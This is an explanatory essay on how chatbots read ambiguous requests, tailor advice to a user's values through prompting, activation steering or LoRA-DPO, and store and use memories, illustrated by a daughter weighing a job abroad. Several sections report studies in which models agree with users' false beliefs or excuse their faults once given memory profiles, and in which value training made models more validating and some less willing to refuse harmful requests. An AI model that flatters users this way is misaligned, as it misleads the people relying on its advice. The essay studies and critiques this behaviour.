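A good clarifying question separates the likely readings of the request. A user can answer "Would you like help deciding, or help writing to the firm?" in a few words. An open question such as "Can you tell me more about your situation?" takes a paragraph to answer, and the chatbot may still not know which reading is right.

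The numbers in the rule are guesses, and *p* is the hardest to estimate. A model may not be right 90% of the time when its output gives 90% confidence. Developers could instead count how many of ten drafts agree, but this has the weakness described earlier. They could check either estimate against how often users correct the chatbot's reading. Even rough numbers are useful for showing that two requests with equally uncertain readings can call for different responses.

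### When politeness hides the meaning

Taking a refusal or an offer literally can mean misreading what the person wants, and the conventions differ between cultures. In Iran, *taarof* is a system of ritual politeness in which a guest may refuse tea she wants, and the host is expected to offer it again. A taxi driver may refuse a fare he expects the passenger to pay.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested five language models on 450 role-play scenarios involving taarof. The models were 40 to 48 percentage points less accurate than native Persian speakers when taarof was the appropriate response. Prompting in Persian improved the results. Replies that scored as polite on standard measures often broke the rules of taarof, as "Thank you, that's very kind" would if said to the taxi driver. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

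A user seeking advice may speak indirectly to a chatbot, which can mislead it. If the chatbot offers to draft a letter and the user replies, "Oh, I don't want to be a nuisance," she may be hoping that it will offer again. The chatbot can say that it is no trouble and include a short draft, which she can ignore.

She may also report what somebody else said. Suppose the daughter writes, "My brother says he can manage on his own, so don't worry about that." Taken literally, this removes the main reason for her to stay. But he may have said it because a good brother is supposed to, and she may be expected to refuse. If the chatbot treats the care as settled, it could give her confident advice based on a misunderstanding. She knows her brother, so it would do better to ask her, "Do you think he meant it, or was he being kind?"

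The chatbot shouldn't use her nationality to answer that question. Plenty of Iranians speak bluntly to their siblings, and people everywhere say "I'm fine" when they aren't. A guess based on a group would have the same two weak links as a guess about her values.

Research on clarifying questions offers little help here. Su and Cardie used AmbigQA, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, as did Baan and colleagues, who call it very US-centred. Its ambiguities concern dates, places and people with the same name, so a model could learn to resolve all of them and still accept the taxi driver's offer.

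### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The two companies have published guidance on how their models should read requests. OpenAI's is in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026 and which now has faithfulness to human intent as its foundation. In announcing the change, OpenAI explained that models need to understand people's intentions and values, as well as their instructions, to use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

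In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one. He reports that OpenAI wants its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings where it can. It should check with the user if she might not stand by the request after reflection, and seek clarification as needed. This order of preference fits the arithmetic above, in which stating an assumption is often less of a burden than asking a question.

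*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information. If the daughter asks for a formal letter, the model should keep it formal even though she usually likes jokes. Old memories can also mislead the model about what a user wants, especially if they record a passing mood.

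OpenAI also limits how far a model may go beyond a request to infer what the user wants. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that a model "that privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the user's and risks paternalism. The model may point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. If the daughter asked at midnight for a message calling her brother selfish, the chatbot could suggest waiting until morning, but it shouldn't write a gentler message and present it as what she asked for.

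This warning partly conflicts with another part of the guidance, which Mowshowitz reports as saying that models should, when possible, integrate context silently or naturally. That is sensible for a preference such as short paragraphs. But if a model silently uses last month's conversations to conclude that the daughter wants permission to leave, it comes close to deciding privately what she wants. A developer could reconcile the two by having the model adapt its style to context without comment but mention any inference about her purpose.

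In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, the unstated standards an answer should meet, and the person's autonomy and wellbeing. Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed. Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and it tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

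Anthropic also lists two of the misreadings in the daughter's case among the faults of an overcautious model: lecturing when nobody asked and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Most people asking about a father's bank account would be relatives trying to pay a bill, and an explanation of power of attorney would serve them well.

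Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's guidance as mostly principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October revision, if anything, widened this contrast. It probably makes little practical difference to how requests are read. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term wellbeing, which might make it quicker to raise a concern the daughter hasn't mentioned, but both companies would still leave the decision to her.

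A model's behaviour can also differ from its published guidance. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that in many of the Spec's examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in guidance about intent, because hardly anyone disputes the general principles that a model shouldn't be completely literal and shouldn't overrule its users. The angry email is arguably one of these easy examples, since most people would agree that a brief suggestion to wait does no harm.

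A harder example would put two of the principles in conflict. Suppose the daughter says on Monday that she would never forgive herself for leaving, and on Thursday she asks, without explanation, for an email accepting the job. Just writing the email may ignore something that matters deeply to her, but bringing up Monday's remark may reopen a painful decision. One reasonable answer is to write the email in full and add one sentence: "On Monday you were worried about how you'd feel if you left, so I can also draft a request for more time if you'd like one." Some people would find even that intrusive, and the example would be more useful if the company explained why it thinks they are right or wrong.

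## Shaping the answer to the user's values

Suppose the chatbot has correctly understood that the eldest daughter wants its opinion on the job abroad, and it has a profile of her values from a questionnaire. It still has to use that profile to change its answer. Developers can make it do so by adding an instruction, altering the model's activations while it writes, or training extra weights.

### From an instruction to extra weights

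The simplest method is for the developer to add an instruction, such as "This person strongly values caring for the people close to her", to the text the model reads before it answers. Examples can also help. When Mahbub and colleagues steered models towards the views of groups, such as a nationality or a political party, examples of the group's answers worked better than a description of the group alone. Examples that fitted together beat equally accurate ones that didn't by about eight percentage points on two opinion surveys. The researchers didn't test individuals, whose opinions may fit together less neatly.

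Activation steering can push an answer towards a value, just as it can change a model's guess about a user's identity. The developer adds a direction to the model's activations, at a chosen strength, while the model writes. To find the direction, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same dilemmas, only one of which expresses the value, runs them through the model and averages the differences in activations. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) builds directions for cultural values this way, using pairs that never mention a country so that the directions don't come from the model's associations with a nationality.

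The most demanding of the three methods trains new weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for some of its weight matrices. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-16 adapter for it has only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

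Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a way to train those weights on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each pair, it compares the model in training with the original:

margin = log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)

Training increases the margin. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected answer becomes half as likely, the margin is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. When the aim is to instil a value, "preferred" means only that the answer expresses the value, so the rejected answer may be better advice.

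| Method | What the developer needs | Main cost | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Any chatbot that accepts instructions | A few more sentences for the model to read each time | Delete the sentences |
| Activation steering | Access to the model's activations | Pairs of answers for each value, and a search for a safe strength | Stop adding the direction |
| LoRA with DPO | Access to the model's weights | Pairs of answers and a training run for each value | Detach the adapter |

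Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared all three methods. They made one direction and one adapter for each of Schwartz's 19 values, using about 137 pairs of answers per value. All users share the same directions and adapters, so a new user needs no new training. The experiments cost roughly $900 and took about 24 hours of GPU time.

### Choosing two values out of 19

Most of a person's values have no bearing on a given question, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh select a few before they change the answer. A language model first rates the relevance *r* of each value to the request: 1 if the value is central, 0.5 if the link is partial and 0 if there is none. The system multiplies this by the user's centred score *u*, which is positive for values she rates above her own average:

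selection score = *u* × *r*

The system then takes the two values with the highest scores. If every relevance rating is 0, as when the daughter asks how long a visa takes, it does not change the answer. The limit of two comes from activation steering, where adding more directions weakened each one and risked incoherent text.

With invented scores for the daughter, the job offer gives:

| Value | Her centred score *u* | Relevance *r* | *u* × *r* |
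|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Self-direction in action | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Achievement | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Interpersonal conformity | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The system selects caring and self-direction. The instruction also lists, as lower priorities, up to two relevant values with negative scores, in this case achievement and conformity.

The rule works for these numbers, but it can select an irrelevant value when a relevant one scores below zero. Suppose her score for self-direction were −0.1. Protection of nature is irrelevant to the job, so it would score 0 and rank above self-direction, and the chatbot might bring the environment into a decision about her parents. The published formula doesn't prevent this. An appendix describes the selected values as "scenario-relevant", so the researchers' program probably excludes irrelevant values, but a developer who copied only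 the formula would reproduce the mistake.

Removing irrelevant values would move self-direction into second place, at −0.1. The instruction would then list it as something she "STRONGLY values", although she rates it below her average. It could also appear among her lower priorities. A safer rule would select only values with positive *u* and positive *r*, even if only one qualifies.

The wording exaggerates even in the original example. The shorter instruction presents a score of 0.4 as a strong commitment, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh also tested an instruction describing the user's whole profile, in which the same score counts as "near average".

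### What the selection gained

To test the methods, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had language models write 1,501 first-person dilemmas, each involving a conflict between two values. They chose 152 varied profiles from the questionnaires of 959 American adults and paired each profile with 132 dilemmas kept out of training. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the answers.

Dilemmas like these occur in real use, but the evidence is limited. In a sample of 10,000 chats, only 92 (under 1%) were requests for personal advice, and 23 of those (25%) contained a value tension. With so few requests, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 35%.

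In the table, "match" is the rank correlation between the user's values and the values that a second language model found in the answer. A third model scored the logic from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Match | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values, as an instruction | 0.372 | 3.81 |
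| Activation steering alone | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and the instruction | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| LoRA-DPO alone | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| LoRA-DPO and the instruction | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic details barely helped, which is another reason not to guess users' values from them. Supplying only selected values outperformed supplying all 19 by 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.09), about a fifth of the gap between the unadapted model and the best method.

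Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the advantage to dilution, because the few values that matter get lost in a long profile. They cite *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models could pick whichever of two answers suited a user. The best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time when given about 200 statements of the user's values plus her style preferences, but more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant statements. The second figure is high partly because the researchers had kept only test items that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly with the relevant statements, but the drop is still informative. When the user's values and style preferences favored different answers, the models tended to choose by style. The daughter could therefore get advice that is warm and brief, as she likes, but reflects somebody else's values.

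Dilution doesn't fully explain the gain. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the list of lower priorities from the instruction, the match fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. (The 0.363 comes from a smaller sample than the table's 0.372.) Naming her top two values was no better than describing all 19. The match improved only when the instruction also named relevant values that should count for less. The stronger wording may also have contributed, since the experiment didn't vary it separately.

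Human readers saw a much smaller change than the correlations suggest. In a separate study, 51 people rated how strongly answers emphasised particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The instruction raised their ratings of the selected values by 0.19 points. The study did not include answers from the two stronger methods, so their effect on readers is unknown.

### The loss in logic and the uneven gains

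Stronger adaptation came with lower reasoning scores from the model used as a judge. In another study, 52 human raters gave the unadapted answers 4.10, those with the instruction 4.04 and those with LoRA-DPO and the instruction 3.88. That is an overall drop of 0.22, compared with 0.56 in the automatic scores for the same answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge marked some answers down for their values rather than their reasoning. They may be right, but the human raters agreed with each other very little (a kappa of 0.10), so their ratings are not a reliable correction to the automatic scores. No one rated the steered answers, whose automatic scores had fallen the most. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another small model, Qwen3-8B, steering plus the instruction scored 2.74, below the 3 that the scale defines as adequate.

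Some users also gained less than others. With the best method on Qwen, the match was 0.68 for people who valued equality and justice most, and 0.47 for those who valued achievement most. All three models tested adapted better to people with social priorities than to people with personal ones. The researchers think training has made models cautious and considerate by default, which makes them harder to steer towards ambition or status.

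This is in tension with the audits that found an individualist default. In one of the published examples, the unadapted Llama advised a user to give up an art residency and stay with the people who relied on them. Llama 3.1 8B is smaller and older than the audited models, and its instructions required it to recommend one side in two to four sentences, which may explain the difference. A developer should measure the default of the actual product before correcting it. Adding weight to family on the assumption that every model neglects it could worsen the bias of a model that already favors family.

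### Whether the heavier methods are worth it

LoRA-DPO with the instruction matched users best on both small models, but the instruction accounted for about 60% of the total gain on Llama and 90% on Qwen. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model whose weights outsiders can't change, the instruction raised the match from 0.064 to 0.354, compared with 0.214 for the full profile.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to make models express traits such as honesty and empathy. In the three models that had finished their chat training, the chosen trait initially appeared in about 3% of answers. Training with DPO alone raised this to about 4%, but an instruction raised it to between 16% and 54%, depending on the model.

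*VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) measured how often answers from three small models complied with every applicable workplace value, such as confidentiality or innovation. Depending on the model, 61% to 72% of answers complied with an instruction alone, and 70% to 75% with an instruction plus activation steering. LoRA training on compliant answers reached only 62% to 64%. One model did slightly worse with the instruction than without it, so even a simple instruction needs testing.

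*Do LLMs Have Values?* recommends using prompts for values that respond to them and changing weights only for values that prompts don't shift. That is sensible for advice too. The daughter's priorities are the kind models adapt to most easily. An adapter might be more justified for a user who cares most about achievement, if the answer still sounds like the default after the model is given an instruction.

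### What two values can hide

An answer built around two values may leave out facts that matter for other values. In the art residency example, the user's profile puts achievement and self-direction first, but the user also coordinates medication deliveries for three older neighbours and takes the late bottle shift for a sister's newborn twins. They write that others could step in, but that it would be a scramble and "some small but real harms could slip through".

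Every version that used the profile recommended the residency, which is reasonable for this person, but they treated the neighbours very differently. The full-profile answer mentioned that leaving could cause "some inconvenience and minor harm". The answer with two selected values contradicted the user's message by stating that arrangements seemed to be in place. The answer from activation steering didn't mention the neighbours or the twins.

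One example can't show how often this happens, and the match score wouldn't reveal it. An answer that ignores the neighbours may even score better for a user who ranks caring low. The logic score does account for missing trade-offs, so part of its decline may reflect real omissions, not just a biased judge.

The instruction also bars the model from naming the values in its reply. This avoids jargon, but the daughter cannot see that the chatbot put her parents above her career because of a questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh themselves warn that people are likely to find advice more persuasive when it matches their values, and they suggest telling users when content is tailored. A plain phrase such as "since your parents come first for you" would do this without jargon.

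A developer can keep the selection and still follow the rule that a user's values may change how much weight a fact gets but not whether the answer includes it. The instruction could be: "Give most weight to caring for her parents and making her own choices. Include every fact she mentioned that could change the decision, including facts about her career."

### When a push towards one value moves others

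Changing one of a chatbot's values tends to change related values too. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) measured this effect for both prompting and training, and found that tests of the target value alone mostly miss it.

In activation steering, the pattern depends on how the developer finds the direction. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for 20 values with Schwartz's circle. Directions based on differences in activations partly reproduced the circle, with a correlation of up to 0.51, and pushing towards one value tended to lift compatible values and suppress opposing ones. Methods that adjust the direction until the model gives the desired answers worked about as well on the target value but moved the other values less predictably. The correlation was weaker, at most 0.33, in the version of the model trained to follow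 instructions, which is the kind chatbots use.

Even the orderly pattern can misrepresent a user. Caring and achievement lie on opposite sides of the circle, so pushing an answer towards caring may suppress achievement. The daughter rates achievement only slightly below her average, but the push could remove it from the answer she gets.

A direction may also capture something broader than its label. Mittal and colleagues first built directions from answers that followed all the relevant workplace values and answers that broke them. The directions for different values were almost identical, with similarities of 0.91 to 0.94 in their examples, where 1 means the same direction. The directions had apparently captured a general tendency to comply. Changing one value at a time in the prompts reduced the similarities to between 0.09 and 0.45, but still didn't give independent control of each value.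 A developer who steers towards "caring" should check that the result is more attention to the parents and not just a nicer tone.

### What training changes by accident

The May 2026 study by Arora and colleagues covers 15 traits and eight open models. Training a model to express one trait often led it to express others as well. Creativity and innovation appeared together, as did justice and fairness. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed these side effects.

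Models trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused harmful requests more often, and models trained for violence or deception refused them less often. Surprisingly, models trained for creativity refused least, possibly because of how the researchers built the data. Whenever a trait appeared only in the answer that the original raters had rejected, the researchers reversed the pair and rewarded that answer. They reversed about half of the pairs for creativity, and some of the answers they rewarded as a result may have been unsafe.

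Whichever trait the researchers chose, the models also became more empathetic and validating. Arora and colleagues conclude that value training makes models more sycophantic, but they measured empathetic and validating language, not whether the models endorsed users' mistakes. They also combined the training with an instruction in these tests, so the training may not be the only cause. The concern is still reasonable, because Ibrahim and colleagues, whom they cite, found that training models to be warmer increased both sycophancy and factual errors.

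Training can change the values in a chatbot's answers even when nobody intends it to. In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on seemingly neutral material, such as mathematics, medicine and law, and found that the values in the models' answers drifted. A company that trains its chatbot on documents about care costs should therefore repeat its audit of the chatbot's default values afterwards.

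Their alternative is to leave the main model unchanged and have a smaller one rewrite its answers. Training rewards the rewriter both for matching the target values and for preserving the facts. It scored 0.87 for consistency with the original text, compared with 0.49 to 0.84 for larger commercial models that received only instructions. Some of those models came slightly closer to the target values but lost more of the content. In one example, GPT-4o added material on sustainable practices when rewriting advice about prioritising tasks.

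When a rewriter adapts advice, it will probably keep the gaps in the first answer, because it learns to keep that answer's content. If the main model never mentioned the mother's health, a version rewritten for a user who values caring may be warmer about the parents but still not mention her health.

### Three answers to the eldest daughter

Suppose the daughter has told the chatbot that the new job pays double, that her mother fell twice last winter and that the firm wants an answer by Friday. She asks what it would do. An answer with an individualist default might read:

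> "I'd take it. You've worked hard for this, and an offer like it may not come again. Your parents can get help at home, and you can call often and visit. Feeling guilty doesn't mean you're making the wrong choice."

It leaves out the falls and treats her concern for her parents as guilt. With caring and self-direction as the selected values, and achievement as a lower priority, the answer could become:

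> "I'd turn it down. Your mother has fallen twice, and you'd want to be close by if she fell again. You can look for work nearer home without being rushed by a firm's deadline."

This fits her profile, but it doesn't mention the salary, which could pay for a carer. She might accept the advice precisely because it appeals to what she cares about, without noticing what is missing. A better version keeps the same priorities, tells her that it has used them, and leaves the case for going in view:

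> "You've told me your parents' care comes first and making your own choices comes next, so I've weighed it that way. I'd ask the firm before Friday if you could start later, once your mother has regular help. If they refuse, I'd stay, though you'd be giving up double the pay, which could cover a carer, and you may not get another offer like it. If your career matters more than I've assumed, I'll think it through again."

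## Storing, using and correcting what the system believes about a user

If the eldest daughter says that her parents' care comes first, the chatbot can use this for the rest of the conversation. To use it next month, the chatbot needs a memory, a store of information about her that carries over between conversations. A misreading usually does no further damage if it is confined to a single answer, but once stored in memory it can affect every later answer until somebody corrects it.

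### From a remark to the prompt

According to *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system usually extracts facts and preferences from past conversations, stores them, retrieves the ones that resemble a new request, and inserts these into the prompt. A belief about a user's values can go wrong at each step.

When the system extracts values from a conversation, it can mistake a passing remark for a principle. It might store the daughter's March complaint about her mother's calls as "values independence from her family". Google has acknowledged similar errors in Gemini. In an example reported by Android Authority, Gemini may infer that a user loves golf when the user is just a supportive parent.

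The usual problem with stored entries is that they go out of date. An entry such as "won't move away from her parents", saved while the daughter's father was in hospital, may still be there after he recovers. Even if she tells the chatbot that he is better, the old entry may remain beside the new one, and the model then has to work out which is current.

Retrieval often depends on similarity. The system converts each entry and each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares them:

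similarity of *a* and *b* = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Suppose the complaint about the calls has the embedding (4, 3), a request for birthday present ideas for her mother has (3, 4), and a question about visas has (−3, 4). All three have length 5. The complaint's similarity to the birthday request is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, because both concern her mother, and its similarity to the visa question is 0. The system therefore leaves the complaint out of the visa answer but retrieves it for the birthday request, where it doesn't help.

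Some products select information in more elaborate ways. Google, for example, uses a technique it calls "context packing" because a person's emails and photos far exceed what Gemini can read at once. Other products hardly select at all. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots increasingly put a fixed list of memories into every new conversation, so the complaint would also be present when the user asks the visa question.

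After a memory is inserted, the model still has to determine how to use it. Xiang and colleagues tested this by placing a user's mistaken recollection, such as being taught at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, before a factual question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that matched the user's mistake rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. The question was neutral, so the user had not asked the model to agree with anything.

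### What OP-Bench found

Over-personalisation is the use of personal information where the request doesn't call for it. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, built 1,700 test items to measure it, based on long conversations involving 20 people. The items cover three kinds of failure:

- Irrelevance (418 items): the chatbot mentions personal details that the question doesn't need. Some items are bait, as when a software engineer asks what to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew.
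- Repetition (882 items): answers to different questions keep returning to the same interest or memory.
- Sycophancy (400 items): the chatbot accepts a false fact, a false memory or an extreme value judgment that suits the user. One user who cares about efficiency asks whether strict automation isn't "always the best choice".

The researchers tested six models, each without memory and with four different memory systems. Overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better, were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without it. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting value-level sycophancy fell from 83.4 without memory to 43.4 with simple retrieval of past dialogue.

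Some of the published overall scores don't follow from the scores for the separate tasks. Weighting the three kinds of failure equally throughout gives a loss of about 32% to 54%, which is still large.

That loss doesn't show how often memory makes an answer worse in ordinary use. The researchers kept an item only if reviewers judged the answer with memory to be worse than the answer without it, so a drop was almost guaranteed. The prompt also told the models to act as the user's friend and, when relevant, to use the memories to make the answer "personalized and engaging". The models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old.

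In all six models, the overall score fell less with simple retrieval of past dialogue than with the three memory systems that organise or summarise information about the user. This may be because a summary such as "values independence" is easier to apply to any question than a line of dialogue about phone calls, though the experiment didn't rule out other explanations.

Hu and colleagues looked for a cause in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each part of the prompt. Qwen3-8B gave words from memory, on average, more than twice as much attention as words from the user's question, after adjusting for length. This is consistent with memories crowding out the question but doesn't prove it, because the researchers had instructed the model to use the memories and didn't test whether reducing attention to them improved the answers.

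The memory systems also returned entries for questions that had nothing to do with the user. Most of these entries had low similarity to the question, so a stricter threshold would exclude many of them. It wouldn't exclude the bait memories, because they do resemble the question.

Hu and colleagues had limited success with five fixes that filter or condense the retrieved memories before the model answers. With the memory system Mem0, the best fix raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 46.3 to 66.4, compared with 83.1 without any memory. The score on unrelated questions rose from 48.2 to 88.7, but the score for resisting value-level sycophancy rose only from 51.0 to 57.8.

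That difference makes sense, because a model can easily identify a love of pottery as irrelevant to a question about web protocols. But when a committed activist asks whether everyone who disagrees with her is immoral, a relevance filter keeps her activism because it is relevant. The methods that improved OP-Bench scores most also tended to worsen the models' recall of facts about the user, by up to 8.5 points on a separate test.

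### Newer models and the cost of forgetting

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from late 2025 that newer versions have since replaced. They used 200 items in which a memory was irrelevant, 200 in which a memory might lead the model to agree with the user, and 100 in which a memory was useful. The table gives failure rates.

| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Sycophancy | Failed to use useful memories fully |
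|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are also far higher than a user would see in practice, because the researchers used a search procedure to find items that made models fail. For the first two columns, they also counted one bad answer out of three as a failure. The rates are still useful for comparing models. The better models mostly ignored irrelevant memories, but even the best often deferred to a user's stored beliefs.

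Withholding memories can greatly reduce their misuse, but it can also keep the chatbot from using helpful ones. Inserting only memories with a similarity of at least 0.6 to the request cut average failures from 50% to 0% for irrelevant memories and from 88% to 14% for sycophancy, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having another language model choose the memories cut failures with irrelevant memories to 31% and raised failures to use helpful ones to 27%, but it hardly changed sycophancy.

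The evidence so far suggests that users mind less than developers might fear when a chatbot leaves out some of its information about them. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people made about 1,000 comparisons between answers to their own questions, generated with and without memories about them. They didn't consistently prefer the answers that used memory, and sometimes strongly preferred the ones that didn't.

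### Adapting to values without agreeing with everything

Suppose the chatbot's memory correctly records that the daughter puts family first. If she asks whether to take the job, the chatbot should adapt to her values by giving her parents' care more weight. If she says that no firm would ever hold a post until spring, her devotion to her parents doesn't make that true. And if she admits that she exaggerated her mother's illness to get her brother to come home, her values explain the lie but don't make it harmless. A chatbot that endorsed the claim or the lie because it fitted her profile would be sycophantic.

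Many tests of sycophancy count any agreement as a failure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, first established whether each of the user's claims deserved agreement. It counted agreement as inappropriate only when the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted the claim. Claims based on faith or values have their own category, so a statement such as "my parents come first" doesn't have to be proved true or false.

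They then sent 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the invented user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Adding another person's profile had little effect, so the cause was the match between the profile and the message. The rate rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

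In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students take their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks, then condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. Five models then judged ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit, where readers had decided that the writer was at fault in each one. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

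Adding a memory profile raised the rate of such answers by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The conflicts were not the students' own, so the profiles were little reason for the models to excuse anyone. However, the prompt that introduced the profile also included an instruction to personalise, which may account for part of the rise.

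Together, the two studies suggest that profiles can make a model more lenient towards the user, but the effect varies greatly between models, and some newer ones show little or none of it.

Jain and colleagues also measured "perspective sycophancy", in which a model frames an explanation to suit the user's outlook. The students rated how closely explanations of government policy reflected their own politics. Giving the model access to their chats raised these ratings only when it had inferred their politics accurately. Slanting an explanation of tax policy to suit the user's politics is a fault, but weighing the daughter's decision by her own priorities may be what she asked for. Evaluators therefore can't distinguish good adaptation from bad by how well an answer mirrors the user unless they also consider the request.

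The evidence on long conversations is mixed, but a conversation's content probably matters more than its length. Jain and colleagues found that even unrelated synthetic chats made three of the five models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a long stretch of science and maths questions slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, by 1.45 points, while conversation full of personal details raised it by 1.7 to 2.55. Placing science and maths questions between the user's profile and the message also weakened the profile's effect.

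In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models increasingly adopted the user's position over ten turns of objections. They also gave more weight to the user's immediate wants and less to their long-term goal. Personalisation alone didn't significantly increase these effects, but objections that drew heavily on the user's own language and experience did. A daughter who keeps replying "you know what I've been through with Mum" might change the chatbot's advice without giving it a new reason.

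Developers can reduce the risk by labelling each stored item as a value or a belief. "Puts her parents' care first" is a value and may change how much weight the model gives a consideration. "Thinks firms never delay start dates" is a belief, which the model should check before relying on it. The most balanced prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues tested took a similar approach, telling the model to separate relevant memories from irrelevant ones and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

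### What users can see and change

A user needs to be able to see each stored belief with the evidence for it, correct or delete it, and have a conversation that doesn't use it. The system should also ask before it stores an inference about something sensitive, such as religion. As of late 2026, the three best-known chatbots offer some of these controls, as the table shows. Some features depend on the user's plan, country or settings.

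| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored information | A summary, which may omit details | A list of topics, each with a short file | A list of saved information |
| Evidence for an answer | "Sources" below some answers | Links to past chats it refers to | Tries to identify what it used from connected apps |
| Correction and deletion | In the summary, in saved memories or in a chat | In each file or in a chat | In the list; corrections also in a chat |
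| Answers without memory | A temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Pausing memory | Switching off personal context |
| Sensitive subjects | Can enter memory if the user shares them | Not stored unless the user opts in | Trained not to make unprompted assumptions |

Deleting something in one place may leave it in another. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but leaves the original in place. To remove a saved memory completely, the daughter would have to delete the entry, the chat where she first mentioned it, and any copies in other chats, files or connected apps. Claude's memory entries also remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on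 previous context*.

Private modes also differ. A temporary chat in ChatGPT doesn't add to memory, but it can use existing memories unless the user turns this off before starting. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat that the user later saves becomes an ordinary conversation and may then add to memory. Claude's incognito chats add nothing to memory. Users who also want Claude to ignore what it already remembers about them can pause memory.

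Google lets users view, edit and delete the facts they have asked Gemini to remember (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). Personal Intelligence, which launched in January 2026, can also draw on email, photos and other Google services. Users must switch it on and choose which apps to connect (Google, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). Fortune (2026) reported that Google had trained Gemini not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive subjects. This limits what Gemini assumes in an answer but does not necessarily limit what it stores.

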